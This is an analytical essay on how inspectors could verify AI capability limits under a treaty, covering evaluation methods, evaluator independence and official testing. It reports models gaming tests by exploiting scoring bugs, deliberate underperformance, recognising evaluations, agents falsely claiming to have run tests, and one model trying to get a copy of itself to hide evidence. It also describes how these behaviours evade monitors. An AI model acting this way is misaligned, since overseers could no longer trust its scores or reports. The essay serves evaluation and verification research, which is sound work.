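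Artificial Analysis counts an endpoint as matching the reference if its 95% confidence interval includes 100%. Noisy results make this rule easier to pass. An endpoint with an interval from 83% to 101% would pass, while one with an interval from 95% to 99% would fail, even though its accuracy is almost certainly close to the reference's. A monitoring body that needs to establish that two systems are equally capable should instead require the whole interval to fall within a narrow range, such as 95% to 105%.

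The index cannot cover closed models, because Artificial Analysis has no weights to run as a reference. Some recent Nvidia chips could help, because they can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can issue a signed statement of which weights and software it is running. Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that it reduced output by less than 3% when the chip was handling 64 requests at once. Any change to the weights or software would change the statement, even if the developer had tuned the new model to imitate the old one. The evaluator would have to trust the chipmaker, and the developer would have to agree to use the system. Even then, the statement would identify only the model that answered, and the developer could have a stronger one on other machines.

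## When a model cheats on a test or does less than it can

Even an evaluator that knows which model is answering can get a misleading score. The model may pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test, fail one it could have solved with more computation, or fail on purpose.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026 METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about how the software would score its work.

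METR normally marks such runs as failures. This time it calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. A model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It solves the task properly twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is two in six if cheating counts as failure, two in three if the cheating runs are excluded, and five in six if cheating counts as success. If METR fitted its curve to this task alone, with the slope used in earlier examples (b = 0.6), the horizons would be about 6, 63 and 290 hours.

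METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved those tasks properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and produces a horizon far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's task set stops being reliable. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. It may also bias the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve, because those tasks are then excluded.

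METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A monitoring body could not rely on such scores, because they would come from the party it was supposed to check.

The standard figure of 11.3 hours looks low for a new flagship model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and below Claude Mythos.

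Whether the model complied with a treaty limit of 50 hours would have depended on the rule for scoring cheating. The whole interval for the standard method is below 50 hours, while the other two estimates are above it. Under a limit of 20 hours, the model would comply by the standard estimate but not by the other two. However, the first two intervals both include 20 hours, so neither would establish whether the model complied. An agreement that used time horizons would therefore have to specify in advance how to score a run in which the model cheated.

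METR's usual rule makes sense for stopping a developer from overstating its model's capability. Under a capability limit, though, the rule can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that cheats openly on long tasks gets a shorter horizon. Inspectors could instead treat such a run as missing, repair the fault and try again until they had enough valid attempts at each long task. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. If the model kept cheating anyway, inspectors could record its capability as unmeasured, which would not count as compliance.

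They should also read the runs in which the model cheated. Getting around the scoring software takes some skill at attacking computer systems, which would be relevant to an agreement about cyberattacks.

### How METR looks for cheating

In a June 2025 post, METR reported that recent models were trying to get "impossibly high" scores by cheating. In early 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that on tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful.

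Suppose a model appears to pass half of its runs on long tasks, but 16% of those passes are cheats. Its real success rate is 42%. With the same slope as before, an evaluator who missed the cheating would overstate the model's time horizon by about 70%.

A full METR test involves about a thousand runs. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and staff flag other runs by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. Any cheating in an unflagged run counts as success. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of unflagged successes. If they read 100 and found no cheating, the true rate among unflagged successes would probably be below 3%.

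METR's pre-release assessments have since relied less on this procedure. In September, METR examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, and METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR can inspect one task much more closely than a thousand runs, but a single task shows little about the range of a model's abilities, and the other evidence came from the developer.

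METR refers readers who want its broader view to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on much more information from inside the company. Cheating is probably only part of the reason for the shift, since the strongest models had also become too capable for the old task set. METR still publishes time horizons for public models, using the longer tasks it introduced in November.

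### How hard the evaluator tries

A score also depends on elicitation, including how much computation the evaluator allows. A model that fails a task after generating a million tokens might have succeeded after ten million. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, provided the evaluator has removed successes that came from cheating or memorization.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how much the token budget matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual on five tests. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier parts of the run with the model's own summary. Models could also submit many answers, and a task with a right-or-wrong result counted as solved if any answer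 was correct.

The last column of the table converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, so that the tests are easier to compare.

| Test | Usual maximum budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
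| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, a set of command-line jobs, the gain from a larger budget is large for the size of the increase. It looks small because the study raised the budget by only 37%. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks because it starts counting at one million tokens.

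On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, more tokens do not always help. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the spread around the average is almost as large as the average.

Part of the improvement came from letting models answer again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields, models gained 25 points over their first answers when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9 points without that feedback. The larger gain is more relevant to risks such as hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether the last attempt worked. The smaller gain is more relevant to difficult factual questions, because the person asking often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

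AISI found even larger effects for cyberattacks. On its own set of narrow hacking tasks, it estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the strongest models' 80% time horizons from about 2 hours to 14. A model could therefore comply with an eight-hour limit at the smaller budget and be well over it at the larger one, even if nobody cheated. On a longer exercise, a simulated network attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens.

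Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts them off first. A strong model's time horizon depends largely on its results on those tasks, so METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. A monitoring body that kept its token budget fixed to make scores comparable would therefore miss more of the strongest models' capability each year.

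Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared two security tests by applying lower budget limits to completed runs. Success on Cybench, which tests attacking skills, rose with the budget, although unevenly across models. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best. Because the comparison covers only two tests, the contrast may reflect their design more than any general difference between attack and defence.

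An evaluator can keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" in roughly this way. A flat curve shows that a larger budget would not raise the score, but better tools or prompts still might. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on the capability such methods can elicit.

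Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. AISI estimates that an agent uses billions of tokens on a task that would take a person a week. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, six attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $300,000 if each attempt used one billion tokens. A government-funded inspectorate could pay several times that.

### Failing on purpose

A larger computing budget will not raise the score of a model that is failing deliberately. Research has shown that models can be made to score low selectively. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's account of an AISI report, describes models that could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted. This shows that deliberate underperformance is possible, but not how often it happens without prompting. A party to an agreement that limits AI capability has a reason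 to prompt its models to underperform.

The best evidence against strategic underperformance has come from the reasoning that models write before they answer. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI software to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the measurements were not misleading.

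In its 2026 work, METR found that the leading models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This suggests that reading the reasoning is useful, because a complicated plan should leave traces there. But a model can get a question wrong without a complicated plan, so the absence of suspicious reasoning is better evidence against an elaborate deception than against a simple habit of failing certain tasks.

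### Recognising a test

A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it, or its developer on its behalf, recognises the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment during its runs. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that the model was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. Transformer, which reported Apollo's finding, notes OpenAI's caution that the model may have recognised fewer tests or may have recognised them without saying so.

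OpenAI had also told METR about other incidents in which the model broke restrictions or concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these fairly obvious cases. But it said that a future model with far fewer such incidents could worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognises tests without saying so by giving it two versions of the same tasks, one plainly artificial and the other resembling a customer's ordinary work. If the versions are equally difficult and the scores differ by more than chance, the model is probably treating them differently. Equal scores are much harder to interpret, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests or neither.

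### What an evaluator can see through an API

An evaluator using an ordinary API sees the model's answers, how many tokens it used, and every command an agent runs on the evaluator's machines. This is often enough to catch cheating, because an agent that tampers with the test does so on those machines.

Deliberate failure leaves less evidence than cheating. An evaluator might notice that a model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or that its score falls sharply after a harmless rewording. But if a strong model gave the same answers as a weaker one, its output would contain no sign that it was holding back. Asking ten times as many questions would measure the low score more precisely without showing whether the model could have done better.

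OpenAI gave METR more than ordinary access to GPT-5.6 Sol: the model's raw reasoning, a second version of the model described as "railfree", instructions for setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and answers to a questionnaire. This access helps a great deal when the developer wants an accurate result. But an evaluator that suspects the developer cannot check through the API that the reasoning it receives is complete and unedited, or that the second version is the strongest one the company has.

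Evaluators need to know that training has reduced misbehaviour and not just taught models to escape monitoring. METR considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", even when the developer cooperates, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Whether unscripted use avoids the problem

Users of a preference arena bring their own work, so there is usually no hidden scoring program for a model to exploit. But users still have to judge the result, and a model can win a vote by appearing to have finished the work. Arena's own checks found agents claiming to have run tests they had not run. A voter who sees only the finished answer would easily miss this. METR has a better chance of catching it because its software checks the work and people can read a record of the run.

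Misconduct also happens in ordinary work, as OpenAI found before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "deployment simulation", in which the company takes past conversations with an older model and has the new model write the last reply. Transformer reports that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

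This is far below the 16% that METR found among apparent successes on very long tasks. The two figures measure different behaviour, but METR also found that agents regularly overreached or deceived when tasks were hard, and everyday requests give them less occasion to do so.

An arena's size partly makes up for the lower rate, if someone examines the sessions. Arena's Alignment Index covered 90,000 agent sessions and 27 models, or about 3,300 sessions per model. At a rate of 1 in 400 sessions, a model would have about eight incidents. A model with twice that rate would have about 17, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

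Arenas do much less to find out what a model can do at its best. A visitor who types a quick request and accepts the first reasonable answer has barely tried to elicit the model's best work. The resulting rating may reflect typical use well, but it is weak evidence of what a determined user with a budget of 50 million tokens could achieve.

Models are less likely to mistake unscripted requests for a test, but few of those requests involve the dangerous tasks that a treaty might cover, and most have no answer key. If a model deliberately gave a poor answer, a voter would prefer the other one, and the vote would look the same as if the model couldn't do better. An evaluator could combine some of the realism of unscripted requests with some of the benefits of an answer key by building scored tasks from real users' files and requests, with their permission.

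## Who pays the evaluator and who may edit its report

METR took no payment for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was financially independent of OpenAI, but it did not have full control over what it published. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

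An evaluator's independence depends on four things:

- who funds it
- who gives it access to models and can take that access away
- who can change or block what it publishes
- who chooses which models it tests

A firm that bought ordinary API accounts and relied on fees from AI developers for its income would be in the opposite position to METR. It could test any model on sale and publish without permission, but it might lose a customer over an unwelcome result.

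### Who pays

Arena's public ranking is free to use. The company earns its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the rate in December. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. A developer unhappy with its rating could therefore cut its spending quickly.

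In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家. Arena said in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role. Of the two lead investors, Lightspeed had earlier backed Anthropic and Khosla Ventures had earlier backed OpenAI.

A developer can gain from paying Arena even if nobody alters a score. If the analysis it buys shows why users prefer a rival's answers, the developer can adjust its next model and earn a higher rating from honest votes. A developer that can't afford the service doesn't get that help.

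Artificial Analysis also sells to AI developers. Its founders told Latent Space that it sells businesses a subscription to reports on choosing and running models, and tests models privately for companies that build AI. Nobody pays to appear on the public ranking. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided early funding. Skewed rankings would hurt businesses that use the reports to choose a model, so some of the company's income depends on accuracy.

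Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants and donations, though dedicated grants and commissions pay for some projects. One commission was FrontierMath, for which Epoch accepted terms that gave OpenAI most of the problems and kept OpenAI's role secret for a time. Epoch's mostly philanthropic funding did not prevent this conflict of interest.

METR's current policy is to accept no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. At the illustrative price used earlier, 300 attempts at week-long tasks would cost $300,000, less than half a percent of that sum. METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens, but it can't buy access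 to models that aren't on sale.

### Who controls access and picks the models

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can test any model that the public can use. If a developer closed their accounts, they could open others. But they cannot test models that companies keep for internal use. Epoch AI, for example, has no results of its own for Google's older internal models PaLM and Gopher because it cannot run them. On Arena, developers decide which unreleased versions to submit and which to withdraw.

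METR has access to some unreleased models, usually by agreement with the developer. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the companies. The three without company involvement all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. This suggests that METR's most detailed work on American companies' models depends on their cooperation. It doesn't mean those companies can veto every test, since METR has also published time horizons for other models after their release.

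METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies shaped the process behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could leave quietly, METR set a high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims. Quiet exits create the same problem as private testing on Arena, because readers see only the results of those who stayed.

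Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to personal ties, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

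METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, described below, are evidence that friendship does not decide METR's conclusions. They do not resolve the concern about authority, because even an honest evaluator cannot investigate after a company ends its access.

### Who can change the report

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

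A company's right to block publication can mislead readers even if the company never edits a report. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations are unfavourable and companies block half of those. Readers would see 80 favourable reports and 10 unfavourable ones, so the unfavourable share would appear to be 11% instead of 20%.

METR had somewhat better terms for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though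 it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of its sources, which includes training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore relied on Anthropic for the benchmark scores.

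The assessment still made public something that Anthropic's own report had obscured. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

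Outsiders cannot check how METR weighed the redacted evidence. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these fitted the data about equally well. The redacted evidence helped METR choose within that range. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. A government accused of breaking a treaty could reasonably reject a finding that rested partly on redacted evidence.

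METR's secrecy rules also limit who can check its work. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR needs such rules to get sensitive material. In one of two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

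Epoch and Artificial Analysis largely avoid these problems when they test a public endpoint, because their results contain no confidential information for the developer to remove.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to host a permanent team of outside evaluators, comparing these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. It also says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment. Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with other organisations,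 including Hugging Face.

The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

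| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal |
| Company's power over the report | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto it | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

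Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies it with computing power and equipment, approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

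The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for capability limits. A developer that wants to hide its strongest model will keep it internal, so an evaluator could find that the model exceeds a limit and be unable to tell the public.

Apollo faces a different restriction on what OpenAI employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence from its own staff.

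NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

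OpenAI also has a say in what the assessors study. METR sets its own priorities, but only within its examination of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz considers this close to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

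OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. If assessors found that a model exceeded a capability limit, the same delay would let the developer weaken or withdraw the model before anyone else could test it.

### Whether rivals keep an evaluator honest

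An evaluator paid by the companies it ranks can favour one of them without falsifying anything. It can add a test on which a good customer does well, or change the weights it gives its tests. Different weights could easily have put another model first in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. No evidence has emerged that Artificial Analysis chose its weights to please a customer, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell if it had.

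The standard reply is that favouring one customer angers the others, as Micah Hill-Smith argued when he explained why no laboratory had objected to his company's anonymous tests. Suppose an evaluator earns $100 million a year, including $15 million from a developer that threatens to leave unless its score improves. Assume for simplicity that every customer leaves if somebody exposes the favour. Refusing would leave the evaluator with $85 million, while giving in would keep the full $100 million unless the favour was exposed. If the probability of exposure is q, giving in earns (1 − q) × $100 million on average, which is more than $85 million whenever q is below 15%. If the developer supplied half the income, giving in would earn more than refusing at any q below 50%.

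Rivals raise q because they have the skill to detect a false score and a reason to look for one. Researchers at Cohere, for example, exposed how much Meta was testing privately on Arena. But Cohere had no power to change Arena's rules, and Arena did not adopt the researchers' main proposals.

Rivals also have much less reason to complain about a practice that benefits all of them. Any large developer can use private testing to raise its launch rating, and the public relies on that rating but does not pay for Arena's analysis. The reply is therefore fairly convincing about secret favours to one large developer but weak about rules that suit large developers in general.

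### The same argument between states

Under a capability limit, each government would want the evaluator to test the other side's models thoroughly. Governments would probably care about this more than any company cares about a fair leaderboard, because the stakes include military advantage. But they would find it harder to check the evaluator's work. Cohere could investigate Arena because anyone can visit the site and question the models. A government usually cannot query a rival's internal model, so it could not repeat the test to see whether the score was right.

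A government's complaint that an evaluator is biased would carry little weight with third countries, because a government that wanted to discredit an unwelcome finding would make that complaint whether or not it was true. Businesses choosing between two AI products can try both and form their own opinion.

A monitoring body that got half its budget from each of two governments would be in the same position as an evaluator with one dominant customer, because either government could threaten to stop paying. A treaty could fix contributions in advance and make them hard to withhold, but governments sometimes fail to pay what they owe. The two governments might also both prefer a lenient test if their models were near the limit, much as large developers can all benefit from private testing.

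Existing evaluators would struggle to look neutral. METR belongs to a consortium run by a US government standards agency, partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. China might well object to an evaluator with these ties judging its laboratories, even if the work were careful.

Unlike current AI evaluators, a bank supervisor has legal authority to inspect, and the bank cannot send the supervisor away over an unfavourable report. A treaty could give inspectors similar authority, but they would still need someone to show their evidence to. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The equivalent committee under a treaty would probably include officials from the accused state's main rival, and Anthropic made its redactions to keep that kind of detail from competitors.

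## How a monitoring body could run its own tests through API access

Inspectors under a treaty could build on existing arrangements for official testing. The European Union has the legal power to demand access to commercial models. A US agency tests Chinese models without needing permission, and a network of national institutes has practised testing models together.

### Official testing so far

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models. The office can do so to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations when the information it has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission may request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Developers that refuse face fines, according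 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, *Article 92*.

While the detailed rules were still in draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that the depth of access greatly affects how rigorous an evaluation can be. The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), gives the Commission much stronger rights than any evaluator now has by agreement:

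- It can demand model weights, access to the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.
- It can set a minimum speed and capacity for the endpoint.
- It can make the developer switch off any logging of its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.
- When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months.

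The regulation also partly addresses the problem of secret evidence. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the Commission's file without redactions on the developer's behalf, but they may not share the contents with the developer. A treaty could let an accused government nominate experts on similar terms, though it might be hard to stop them from reporting to their own government.

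It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet. The power also depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe, so the Commission has no comparable leverage over a government's own laboratory.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, needs no such power because it tests models whose weights anyone can download. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, as CAISI noted when it published its first tests of DeepSeek's models. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and NIST, its parent agency, also lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

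In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, using tests it had committed to in advance.

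On the public test GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 60%. Contamination could explain the wider gap on the private test, but V4 Pro may just be weaker at that kind of programming.

CAISI allowed each model about one million tokens per task on PortBench and on its hacking test. Equal budgets allow a fair comparison between models, but the UK AI Security Institute found that hacking ability keeps rising as the budget grows, up to 50 million tokens, so CAISI's scores could not show that a model was below a limit. China would also have little reason to accept an American agency's verdict, although it could repeat the public tests itself.

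The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, has no legal powers and runs joint exercises to improve testing methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a "proof-of-concept". The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

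The third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's list of nine participants includes neither China nor the United States. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. These exercises show that officials from different countries can agree on how to run a test, but no participant stood to lose anything from the result.

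START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent with more at stake. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues note that this helped each side check the performance of the other's missiles. The parties therefore accepted limits on what their weapons could do as well as on how many they had.

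### What the verification literature says about capability tests

Most plans for verifying an AI treaty concentrate on chips and data centres. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, but none is a capability test. They suggest that inspectors visiting a developer could check whether it carries out evaluations properly, but leave the verification of required evaluations to future work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report gives capability more weight, listing model capabilities alongside the location and use of chips. Under Article XIII of MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body could require evaluations at its own sites or at monitored ones, and share summaries with the parties.

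Scher and Thiergart say a sound evaluation requires that inspectors have the right model, that both sides can protect their secrets, and that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. They consider the first two conditions "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations but expect the third to need long scientific work. They also argue that outside testing almost certainly requires the developer's participation, though not necessarily its honesty. It makes sense to design a procedure that works without that honesty, because inspectors most need to test dishonest developers.

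According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to establish that a party's declarations are accurate, that the declared models obey the rules, and that the party has declared everything. Testing a model through an API helps mainly with the second task, somewhat with the first, and hardly at all with the third.

Several researchers doubt that API access is enough even for the second task. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With the weights, auditors can examine the model's internal workings, search systematically for inputs that change its behaviour, and train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise recommends that public bodies have partial or full access to a model's internals and audit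 models during development.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly answers this. It treats API access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the same test works on any model, whatever its design. It also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee fails if the developer can recognise the auditor's requests and treat them differently. The two positions are otherwise compatible, since deeper access matters most when inspectors need to show that a model can't do something.

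Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain how several imperfect checks can support one another. If a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, and the two are independent, it has a 1% chance of evading both. Two API tests would not give this protection, because a developer that evaded the first by weakening its model would evade the second the same way. Combining an API test with a whistleblower programme would come much closer, because the engineers who weakened the model could still report it.

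### Which models to test, and through which accounts

Each party would first declare every model above an agreed size, including those it keeps for internal use. For each model, it would list the endpoint, the available effort settings and any filters. It would also file a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one weight. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an inspector who later gained access to them could use it to check that they were the ones declared.

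Inspectors would then test each released model through a declared endpoint provided by the developer, with its filters off and the highest effort setting available. They would also test through ordinary accounts bought under other names, to see whether customers were getting a stronger model than the one declared.

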